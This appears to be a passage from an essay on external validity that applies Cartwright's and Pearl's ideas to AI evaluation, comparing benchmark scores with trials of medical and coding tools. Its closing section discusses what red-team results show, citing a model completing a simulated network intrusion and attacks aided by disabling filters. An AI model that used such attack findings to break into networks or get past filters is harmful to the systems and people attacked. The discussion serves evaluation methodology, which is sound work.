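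It is not obvious how abstract the shared principle should be. When Cartwright told the story earlier, in *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, she wrote the principle in terms of "sufficient resources" instead of extra feeding. The two versions aren't equivalent, because a family could have enough resources and still not give the child more to eat. She says she knows of no scientific method for finding the right level of abstraction, and that choosing it takes both theory and local knowledge.

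An abstract description can also make a result more useful than it looks, because very different things may fit it. Economists have studied how stadium vendors and bicycle messengers change their working hours when their pay temporarily rises. If these are cases of one stable relationship between pay and hours, the findings could help predict what quite different workers will do. But Cartwright points out that a study can only measure such a relationship. The reason to believe it is stable has to come from elsewhere, usually a well-supported theory.

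She illustrates the causal chain with an example from British child welfare, where social workers press some parents to attend parenting classes. A father who attends may learn how to help his child. In some communities, though, attending under pressure may be a public humiliation, which can lead to aggression, some of it towards the child. The harm arises this way only where attending is humiliating, so neither good nor bad results in one community would show whether the classes do harm in another. She offers this as a possibility that worries social workers, not as an established finding.

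The four requirements overlap. We could say that mothers in Bangladesh didn't fit the description "the person who controls the food", that control over food was a missing support factor, or that the chain broke between what the mother knew and what the child ate. An official doesn't need to choose between these descriptions, since each leads them to ask who feeds the child.

### Where the average comes from

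Cartwright also explains the role of support factors with a formula. Suppose that one causal principle governs the outcome *Y* for every individual *u* in a study:

$$Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)\,X(u) + W(u).$$

*X* is the treatment, *a* is a baseline and *W* is the net contribution of other causes that simply add to the outcome. The size of the treatment's contribution depends on *b*, which stands for all the support factors together and can differ from person to person.

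In the trial, one group gets treatment level *x* and the other gets *x*′. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average, the difference between the groups is

$$T = \big[\langle a\rangle_x - \langle a\rangle_{x'}\big] + \big[\langle b\rangle_x\,x - \langle b\rangle_{x'}\,x'\big] + \big[\langle W\rangle_x - \langle W\rangle_{x'}\big],$$

where the subscript says which group the average is for. The next step needs an assumption, that *X* is statistically independent of *a*, *b* and *W*. In other words, knowing which group someone is in gives no information about their baseline, support factors or other causes. Then *a* and *W* have the same averages in both groups and drop out, and *b* has a single average, so

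$$T = \langle b\rangle\,(x - x').$$

Random assignment is supposed to secure this independence. Cartwright (2013) notes in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction* that it does so only in the long run, over indefinite repetitions of the same experiment. In any one trial, the groups can differ by chance.

Suppose a tutoring scheme adds 10 points to a pupil's test score if the pupil has a quiet place to study, and nothing otherwise. Let *x* be 1 for pupils in the scheme and *x*′ be 0 for the rest. If 80% of the pupils in the trial have a quiet place, the average effect is

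$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.$$

In a town where only 20% have one, the effect is two points. An official who expected eight would be disappointed, even though the causal principle is the same in both places and nobody made a mistake in the trial.

The average effect can also change sign. If the scheme lowers scores by five points for pupils without a quiet place, perhaps because the extra homework leaves them less time to sleep, the average effect is 7 points in the trial and −2 in the town. An average effect of zero doesn't show that a treatment does nothing, because it may help some people and harm others by the same amount.

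Cartwright thinks it is mostly bad advice to look for trials in places like your own, though official guidance often recommends it. The US Department of Education, for example, asks for trials in typical schools, including "school settings similar to yours". Apart from coincidence, the average effect will be the same only if every combination of support factors is as common in the target as in the study, which is rare. Researchers also tend to list similarities without knowing which ones matter. In one well-known American housing study, the researchers said that the results should apply only to families whose homes, surroundings and reasons for moving resembled those of the participants, who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s. Cartwright asks why the list leaves out where the study's cities were.

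The study's mix of support factors also isn't necessarily a good one to copy. If the town in the example opened a study room for every pupil who needed one, tutoring would add 10 points, compared with an average of eight in the trial. (The town would have to count the cost of the rooms, and the rooms might raise scores by themselves.) An official who knew only the trial's average wouldn't think of opening them.

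### The premises to add

In *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, Cartwright treats evidence as a relation between three things: a fact, a hypothesis and an argument that connects them. A trial result isn't evidence about another place until someone supplies the argument. The weakest valid one she can find has three premises:

1. The programme can play a causal role in producing the outcome there, in the study.
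2. If it can do so there, it can do so here.
3. At least some people here have the support factors it needs to make a positive contribution.

It follows that the programme will help some people here. The trial supports only the first premise. The other two form a transfer argument, our term for the premises a result needs before it supports a prediction about the target. Organisations that review trials check the first premise carefully, but she knows of nobody who checks the other two as carefully.

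Even this argument shows only that the programme will help some people. It leaves open how many, whether the programme will harm more people than it helps, and whether the outcome will improve overall. When California cut class sizes, for example, reading scores hardly improved.

Cartwright requires evidence for a claim to be part of a deductively valid argument with true premises, so on her account there can never be evidence for a false claim. Most people would say that the police can have evidence against an innocent suspect. Under her standard, though, people must state their hidden premises, and an official can adopt that requirement without the rest. She also warns that the conclusion is no better supported than its shakiest premise. Its support can be much weaker than that. If each of three independent premises has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only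 about 73%.

Cartwright accepts that running more trials in more places helps support the second premise, but asks what justifies extending the results to a place that hasn't been tried. One good experiment on an electron's charge is enough for all electrons, but a bird's colour only sometimes carries over to others of its species. Many causes depend on so many other conditions that success in five places is a poor guide to what will happen in a sixth.

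Another suggestion is to run the trial in the target itself. She answers that nobody quite does this, because the people in the trial are only a sample and the policy will run later, when conditions may have changed. This is true, but it is a weaker objection than she makes it sound. A recent trial on a random sample of the town's pupils requires far fewer assumptions than a trial in another country, and she accepts that such a sample may be representative enough.

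Sometimes similarity hardly matters. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, gives the example of the Heimlich manoeuvre, which has what she calls a stable capacity. It clears a blocked airway in almost anyone because it relies on structures that nearly all human bodies share, so a doctor doesn't need to look for a trial on patients like the one who is choking.

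### Reweighting a result for a new population

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have developed a mathematical treatment of the same problem, which they call transportability. In one of their examples, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to use the result in New York, where people are older. If the researchers know the effect in each age group, they can average those effects again using New York's ages. In symbols,

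$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z),$$

where *z* is the age group, *do*(*x*) means that someone sets the treatment to *x*, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment adds 10 points for people under 50 and two for everyone else. If 70% of people in the Los Angeles trial are under 50, the average effect there is 7.6 points. If 40% of New Yorkers are, the prediction for New York is 5.2.

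With a quiet place to study as *z*, this method gives the same 8 and 2 points as Cartwright's formula. The difficult part is knowing whether *z* is the right variable to reweight by. Pearl and Bareinboim use a diagram to decide this. Arrows run from causes to effects, and extra markers point at each variable that may work differently in the two cities. Leaving a marker off a variable is a substantive claim that it works the same way in both. Reweighting by *z* is correct if, among people with the same *z* and the same treatment, the marked differences have no further effect on the outcome.

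They show why the diagram is needed by replacing age with language skill. Suppose the trial recorded language skill, which doesn't influence the treatment's effect but tends to increase with age, and New Yorkers have more of it. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers simply learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles average is correct for New York, and reweighting by language skill would make it wrong. But if New Yorkers have more language skill because they are older, the Los Angeles average is wrong for New York. The language skill data could be identical in both cases, so the researchers couldn't tell which case they were in, however much of this data they had.

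Reweighting fails if a marker points directly at the outcome, because then people of the same age with the same treatment may fare differently in the two cities for reasons nobody recorded. It also fails if New York has a group that the trial left out, such as people over 80, unless the researchers are willing to guess the effect in that group. Pearl and Bareinboim's method reveals such failures. They proved that if their procedure finds no formula, no calculation can determine the answer from the assumptions in the diagram and the data that the researchers expect to have.

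The method can also represent what happened in Bangladesh. We would draw one arrow from the project's food to what the child eats and another from what the child eats to the child's growth. We would put a marker on what the child eats, because households in the two countries may share food differently. If extra food has the same effect on a child's growth in both countries, and no hidden cause affects both eating and growth, researchers could combine the Indian evidence on growth with a small pilot in Bangladesh that recorded only what children ate. Such a pilot might take weeks instead of six years. But someone would first have to suspect that households share food differently, and that suspicion has to come from outside the mathematics.

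Cartwright therefore disagrees with Pearl and Bareinboim less about the arithmetic than about which part is hard. Pearl and Bareinboim show what follows once somebody has a diagram, while Cartwright is mostly concerned with what could justify drawing it and whether a label such as "extra food" refers to the same thing in both places. In *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, she adds that people choose randomized trials precisely when they don't know all the causes of an outcome, and concludes that the same ignorance makes the results "practically useless for prediction".

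Her own formula suggests that this is too strong. The causes in *W* cancel out of the average effect, so researchers can predict the effect in a new place without knowing about them. They only need to know about the support factors in *b*, which may be far fewer. To predict the outcome itself, they would also need to know about the causes in *W*.

### The extrapolator's circle

All of this requires knowledge of the target, which creates a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a study's result to a target, we have to know that the two are similar in the ways that matter. But if we know that much about the target, we may already know what the treatment would do there, and then we don't need the study. For example, toxicologists test chemicals on rats because they can't ethically test them on people. If they had to know exactly how a chemical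 acts in people before they could use the rat results, they would have no reason to run the rat tests.

*Against external validity* (Reiss 2018) reviews several proposed solutions. Steel's own solution is to compare the steps by which the cause acts, but only at selected points. A difference between the study and the target in an early step should show up in later steps, so it is enough to check one point downstream of wherever we expect differences. In Bangladesh, an evaluator could have checked what children ate without investigating shopping, mothers-in-law and household sharing separately. This saves a lot of work but misses any difference that affects the outcome by another route. Reiss objects that researchers often don't know the steps even in the system they studied, especially in the social sciences, and reports that Steel largely concedes this for those fields.

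Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, has suggested using background knowledge to identify the relevant features, measuring them, and estimating from several studies how much each one matters. This requires many studies, and the features must combine according to some rule. Guala also describes changing the target instead. When the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned rights to radio frequencies, the possible rules were too complicated for theorists to predict how bidders would behave. Experimenters tested rules in a laboratory, and the real auction followed the ones that had worked best. In Cartwright's terms, the commission rebuilt the laboratory's nomological machine in the real auction. Few targets can be changed this way, and Reiss notes that differences between the laboratory and the real auction remained and could have mattered.

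The circle is hardest to escape when the only way to learn about the target is to measure the very effect we want to predict. Often we can measure something easier instead. In the tutoring example, the official needs a local survey to learn that 20% of pupils have a quiet place to study, and still needs the trial for the 10 points, because the survey doesn't show what tutoring would do. So the circle seems to be a problem of effort more than of logic. It becomes a serious obstacle when nobody knows what the support factors are, because then nobody knows what to put in the survey.

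### Starting from the target

Reiss would begin with a hypothesis about the target and look for whatever evidence bears on it. Researchers say that a study has "internal validity" if it is right about the cases studied and "external validity" if its conclusion also holds elsewhere. Reiss objects that these terms encourage people to establish something about a convenient system first and then ask how far it extends.

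Part of his argument is numerical. Suppose the best direct study of the target would make us 70% confident in a hypothesis about it, and the alternative is to experiment on another system and then draw an inference to the target that is 85% reliable. The experiment would have to be at least 82% reliable for the alternative to be worthwhile, since 0.85 × 0.82 is about 0.70. He regards 85% as very generous for an inference of this kind.

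Multiplying the two figures slightly understates the support from the indirect route, because the hypothesis could be true of the target even if it were false of the other system. The calculation also treats the two routes as alternatives, although researchers can use both. Even so, a very rigorous experiment can't make up for a weak link between the experiment and the target.

His best examples come from cancer research. Scientists found that vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, caused angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare cancer, in rats and mice. Doctors later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. Liver cancer in general has many causes, so a few extra cases among factory workers would have been hard to interpret, but hardly anything else could explain a cluster of angiosarcomas. Researchers learned from the animal experiments what to look for in people, and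 the human cases then provided the proof, so nobody had to show that a rat is a good model of a person.

Reiss's other main example is less convincing. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has observed that every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals causes cancer in at least one species. If a new chemical causes cancer in people, we should therefore expect it to test positive in animals, and Reiss counts a positive test as support for that hypothesis without any appeal to external validity. But we would also need to know how often chemicals that are harmless to people test positive in animals. If most of them did, a positive test would be very weak evidence. Reiss accepts that a positive test doesn't justify the hypothesis by itself. The agency's rule is also a generalization from past chemicals to new ones, so we still have to ask when it carries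 over.

Cartwright's view is closer to Reiss's than the title of Reiss's paper might suggest. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, also call it unhelpful to demand external validity, because doing so "expects too much" of a trial while undervaluing what it can contribute. They want researchers to combine trials with other methods and with theory to find out why things work, not just what works.

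Her recent practical writing starts from the target as well. In *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) advise officials to draw the steps by which a policy should lead to its outcome in their own setting, and to examine each step separately. An example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados, where one step runs from higher shop prices to lower sales. Sales could fall because shoppers don't want to pay more, or because the higher price reminds them of government warnings about sugar. Shoppers have to notice the higher price in either case, but the reminder works only if they also connect the price with the tax, remember the warnings and care about their health. An official who thinks only that "the tax lowers sales" wouldn't know which of these conditions to check.

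The guide also asks what could stop or weaken each step, and what could protect it. In the drinks case, manufacturers found cheaper ways to make their products and so didn't need to raise prices as much. For each step, officials then collect eight kinds of evidence:

| Evidence that | For the step from higher prices to lower sales |
| --- | --- |
| The cause occurs | Shops do raise their prices |
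| The effect occurs | Sales fall |
| Nothing else accounts for the effect | No cold summer or recession explains the fall |
| The timing and size are right | Sales fall soon after the price rise, and by a plausible amount |
| The support factors are present | Shoppers notice the higher price |
| Nothing blocks the step | Shops don't offset the rise with discounts |
| The cause acts in the expected way | Shoppers say that they buy less because of the price |
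| The wider setting allows it | Shoppers are free to choose other drinks |

Several of these are available only afterwards, so an official who has to decide beforehand must rely mainly on the support factors, the possible obstacles, the wider setting and general knowledge of how people behave. Cartwright and colleagues also split each piece of evidence into a fact and a reason why the fact is relevant. For example, if gym membership is high, someone still has to explain why that shows shoppers care about their health.

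The guide is much more explicit than the four requirements of 2012 about obstacles and about the separate steps in the chain. But it has no separate category for whether concrete things match their abstract descriptions, which was the main lesson of the Bangladesh case. An official might therefore record that "extra food" was present without checking whether the food was actually extra. CHESS, the research centre at Durham University that published the guide, lists a revised version from February 2026 and a new companion paper that applies the approach to an HIV/AIDS policy in South Africa. The guide illustrates its method with worked examples but doesn't test it, so it is still unclear whether officials who follow it predict better than officials who just look for a similar study.

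For an AI test, a shared principle means that whatever makes the model succeed in the test also operates where someone will use the model. That is false if the model passed by copying a fix from the project's later history. The support factors might include tools, permission to run code, enough tokens and a clear description of the task. An abstract phrase such as "fixed the bug" can also describe different concrete results, since in a benchmark it means that certain software tests pass and at a firm it may mean that an experienced engineer accepts the change. The chain runs from the model's edit through review and release to a product that works for the customer, and a benchmark usually covers only the beginning. A benchmark score also can't replace ⟨*b*⟩ in the formula for the average effect, because the score is only a success rate, while ⟨*b*⟩ is a difference between having the treatment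 and going without it.

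## Test results compared with results in use

Several recent studies report what happened when people used models that had done well in tests.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives standards for judging whether the outcome measure in these studies captures what people care about, whether the AI caused the difference, and for whom the finding should hold. It also warns about problems that older trials rarely faced, such as a control group secretly using a chatbot or a company updating the model halfway through. For a new causal claim, it sets the threshold for statistical significance at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

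### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised trial of medical advice, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. The 1,298 participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models, while the control group used other sources, such as online searches or their own judgement.

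*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of models alone with those of people using them. Given the full scenario in one message, the models identified the condition in 95% of cases and chose the right next step in 56%. For people using the models, the figures were 34% and 44%.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that these people also did no better than the control group. The current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) adds that they did worse at identifying conditions. The comparison with the control group matters more than the fall from 95%, because 34% would have been a good result if people without a model had managed only 10%.

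Raman and colleagues split the 61-point fall into steps by changing one thing at a time:

| Situation | Condition identified |
| --- | --- |
| The model reads a doctor's description | 95% |
| The model reads one message from a user | 83% |
| The model and the user have a conversation | 64% |
| The user names the condition afterwards | 34% |

The first two falls, 31 points in total, come from what the model was told and how. Users often didn't know which details mattered, so a support factor was missing. A better benchmark could capture this problem by using real users' messages and conversations. The last 30 points were lost between the conversation and the user's conclusion. Assuming users could name the condition only when the model had found it, they did so about half the time (34 out of 64). The University of Oxford reports that the models often mixed good and bad suggestions, and that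 users struggled to tell them apart.

The split is approximate. Raman and colleagues point out that changing the conditions in a different order could give different figures for the first two steps. The last 30 points are the remainder, so they include the effects of anything else that differed between the conversations and the trial. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter article by the same researchers, treats these points as showing whether patients follow the model's advice. But the 34% measures whether people could name the condition, and someone who can name it may still ignore the advice.

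It's unclear how much newer models would help. The trial first appeared in 2025, so its models are far behind those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. A perfect score on the doctors' descriptions would add only five points to the 95%. A newer model might also ask better questions and give one clear answer, which could help with the other 61 points, but that improvement would barely change the score on the old test.

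The participants also weren't ill. A real patient knows more about their symptoms than a written scenario describes and has a stronger reason to be careful, but may also be frightened or in pain. We can't tell from the trial which of these differences matters most.

Medical training doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone.

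### Decision support in clinics

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient and wrote a care plan, a language model commented on it, and the health worker revised it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and judged both versions of the plan, without being told which was which.

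After seeing the feedback, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and for 95% of patients they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. Three academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of the patients preferred the revised plans. They judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error from 63% to about 47%.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw almost no improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by 0.9 percentage points, or by 3.6 points among the 59 patients that the academics reviewed. Neither drop is distinguishable from zero. Whether the model appears to improve care plans therefore depends on who grades them, much as an agent's score can depend on the grader.

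The physicians on site may not have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics saw more benefit in the extra treatment the model recommended. The academics had more training, but the physicians on site had met the patients and may have had a better idea of what treatment would achieve. Laboratory tests provide a more objective check for three other conditions. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected.

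The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Better information would therefore have solved less of the problem here than in Bean's trial.

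The study did find a few small benefits, such as a 2.5-point fall in plans that left out a needed medicine. Abaluck and colleagues report that result as significant only at the 0.05 level, so it may not meet the guidelines' stricter threshold. For ethical reasons, nobody treated patients according to the health workers' plans, so the study can't show what would have happened to their health. The cases were also harder than these workers usually handle, and the workers said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician.

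A trial in Kenya did follow patients afterwards. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without a language model built into the patient record. The officers saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Randomising officers instead of patients was sensible, because what an officer learned from the model with one patient could affect how they treated the next. The guidelines recommend considering this kind of spillover when choosing the unit of randomisation.

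The trial measured several links in the chain:

| Link | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The model's urgent warnings were sound | Experts judged 92% of 1,000 warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate |
| Officers acted on them | Fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, not at all in 23% |
| Notes and plans improved | The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were about 70% higher |
| Fewer treatments failed within 14 days | No significant difference (2.2% with the model, 2.0% without) |

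The chain clearly weakened at the second link, where experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow a warning were justified in only 28% of cases. The third link is less certain than it looks, because the experts judged plans from the written record, as the academics in Nigeria had. When Agweyu and colleagues checked particular aspects of treatment, such as whether patients got the correct antibiotics, they found no clear difference.

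The last row needs care because more of the model group's patients came from some clinics than from others. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the model, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the data are also compatible with one more. The model costs four US cents per patient, so preventing five failures would cost about $8 each, not counting staff time or software. The result is good evidence that the tool doesn't have a large effect within two weeks, but only weak evidence that it has no effect.

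A large effect was hardly possible because 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure, so even a perfect tool could have helped only the other 2%. Any benefit from treating high blood pressure would also take much longer than 14 days to appear. The same model might help more in a clinic where treatment fails more often, or less if the staff there ignored more of its warnings. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that researchers still need to test whether the findings hold in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

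Using a language model did help in at least one medical study. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. The model was right on about 86% of the questions eligible for the study. The physicians' accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. They hadn't been told that some of its answers would be incorrect.

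When a model can both help and mislead, the average effect depends on how often it is right. Suppose it raises physicians' accuracy by 15 points on questions it gets right and lowers it by 40 points on questions it gets wrong. If the model is right 86% of the time, the average effect is

$$0.86 \times 15 - 0.14 \times 40 = 7.3$$

points. If it is right 70% of the time, because a clinic sees more unusual cases, the average effect is −1.5 points. These figures are invented, but any clinic that wanted to use the study's result would need to know how often the model is right on its own patients, and whether its physicians can tell when the model is wrong.

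### AI coding tools at one company

Programmers who use AI on short, self-contained tasks usually finish sooner. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which they were 21–56% faster. It also cites METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025. These developers were working on mature projects, so it is unclear whether a firm with both old and new code could use either result to predict its own.

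He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

AI probably caused some, but not all, of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and then kept growing as people used the tools more. Their main estimate is a gain of 46% at the level of use in April 2026. This falls within the range from the short experiments, so here results in use roughly matched test results, although the tools had changed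 a great deal in between.

By the guidelines' standards, the main weakness is that developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. More productive people may use AI more, so heavy use may be partly a result of high output. Two statistical methods designed for staggered adoption estimate gains of only 14% and 18% from starting to use AI, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Setting a target for a measure can also distort it, but He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting their work to inflate the number of pull requests. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size.

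Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but the estimated gain in older projects was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This difference may help explain the slowdown METR found, and it suggests that something about newer code acts as a support factor. He and colleagues can't say whether that factor is the code's age or its more modern technology.

User skill may be another support factor. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of about 160,000 programmers, in which less experienced programmers used AI the most but the gains went to more experienced ones. At the company in He and colleagues' study, gains were similar across engineering grades. A firm with many junior programmers therefore has conflicting evidence about what gains to expect.

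A buyer would also like to know whether a model with a better benchmark score produces a larger gain. To find out, He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after three major model releases, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. They found apparent jumps, but also one just as large after an invented release date in August 2025, when no new model had come out. AI use was rising so steeply throughout the company that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from the effect of more use.

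### Review, release and use

A change that would pass a benchmark's software tests may still fail a firm's code review. A study of one company cites research in which people accepted pull requests written by AI agents less often than others. At the company itself, though, pull requests with an AI label were accepted as often as the rest after the researchers adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change.

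But the company's review process was changing at the same time. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review replaced much of the lost human review. "Accepted" therefore meant something different in 2026 than in 2024, and this kind of mismatch caused the nutrition project in Bangladesh to fail.

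The code doesn't seem to have suddenly got worse. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company's data are private, so outsiders can read the analysis code but can't rerun the study.

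Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work further along the chain. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows estimated output after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

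| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code alone would suggest that AI had transformed software production, but releases increased only moderately. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

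Their explanation is that AI speeds up some stages while people still limit the others. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage. We can see what this implies in a simplified, single-stage version of their model. Let *X* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and *Y* the finished output. If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

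$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

When *X* and *H* both equal 1, *Y* is 1. Raising *X* to 2.8 raises *Y* only to 1.24, and even an unlimited supply of code can't raise it above 1.26. If the firm also doubles *H*, *Y* rises to about 2.27. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights would limit how far code alone can raise *Y*. On this account, a firm short of reviewers would gain little from a model with a higher coding score.

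The bottleneck explanation is plausible, especially given what happened to review at He and colleagues' company. But Demirer and colleagues calculate the elasticity from the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain, so it isn't independent evidence for a bottleneck. The gains might also shrink because AI leads people to save more changes of lower value, in which case the real gain was never large. App use may be flat because the extra apps are poor or because users haven't found them yet.

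The study covers public activity on GitHub, so it provides little evidence about software that companies build for internal use. Adoption wasn't random here either, although the researchers matched people on their earlier activity and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. They also can't measure software quality directly, so if a firm released the same number of products with fewer faults, a count of releases would miss the improvement.

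### Tasks from Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, which publishes an index that combines many benchmarks, also tests models on work that its own staff do. The first round tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on the scoring rubric.

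*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers newer models. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in their analysis of a data centre. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

Epoch's index was an imperfect guide to these results. In October, GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the index and Fable 5.1 ranked lower, but they did equally well on Epoch's tasks. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

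The test used few tasks, all from one research organisation, so the 17-point gap might be smaller or reversed in an accounting firm. Epoch's graders also have a particular idea of good work, which limits how well the results apply to other organisations. For Epoch, applying the results requires far fewer assumptions than applying those of a public benchmark, because the tasks and the standard are its own.

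The results still don't show how much Epoch would gain from using these models. A draft that falls short of an employee's standard might save a researcher several hours, or it might take longer to correct than to write from scratch. Epoch could find out by randomly assigning its tasks to staff with or without a model, then comparing the time taken and the quality of the finished work.

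## What a red-team success or failure supports

A red team wants to know whether something can happen at all, such as a model breaking into a network or giving dangerous advice, whereas Epoch wanted to know how well models usually do its work. A red-team success means an attack worked, so it is usually bad news. One success in 500 attempts can be a red team's main finding, even though it would be a very low benchmark score.

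### One success

A red-team success shows that the outcome is possible in at least one set-up. If the attack really worked, failed attempts don't change that, however many there are. No number of failures can establish that the attack can't work, because that claim covers every prompt, tool and budget that anyone might try.

A single success doesn't show how often the outcome occurs. Suppose a team tries 500 prompts and finds one that works, and that prompt works again in nine of ten repeats. The rate is one in 500 across the team's prompts and about 90% for the one that worked. Neither is the rate for ordinary users, who may never write a similar prompt. Voudouris and colleagues object that red-teaming can't separate what a system does only under contrived provocation from what it would do reliably across the situations that matter. That seems right when a team reports only one success.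 A team can better separate the two by rewording the prompt and removing parts of the set-up one at a time to see when the behaviour stops.

The conditions that made the attack work may also not exist outside the test. If the team turned off a filter or supplied a password, the success is partly due to that help, much as the single fast run in Psillos's example is partly due to the steroid. Someone has to find out separately whether a real attacker could get the same help.

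### No successes in 100 runs

Suppose an attack has the same chance *p* of working in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that 100 runs all fail is (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295.$$

So 100 failures put the upper limit near 3%. For *n* runs, a good approximation is 3/*n*.

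If the true rate were at the limit, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts. If the rate were one in 1,000, a 100-run test would have no successes about 90% of the time, but a million attempts would still produce about 1,000 successes.

The runs may not be independent either. If a team runs ten prompts ten times each, and every repeat gives the same result as the first, it has only ten independent results and the upper limit is about 26%. More importantly, the limit applies only to the set-up that the team used. Another 10,000 failed runs of the same attack would lower the limit for that attack, but wouldn't show whether a better scaffold or a red-teamer with a cleverer idea would succeed.

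An earlier cyber test by UK AISI shows how easily a test with few attempts can miss a capability. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If only passes and fails were recorded, those seven would look the same as attempts that stopped at the first step.

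Failures also go out of date. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

### Failures in safety decisions

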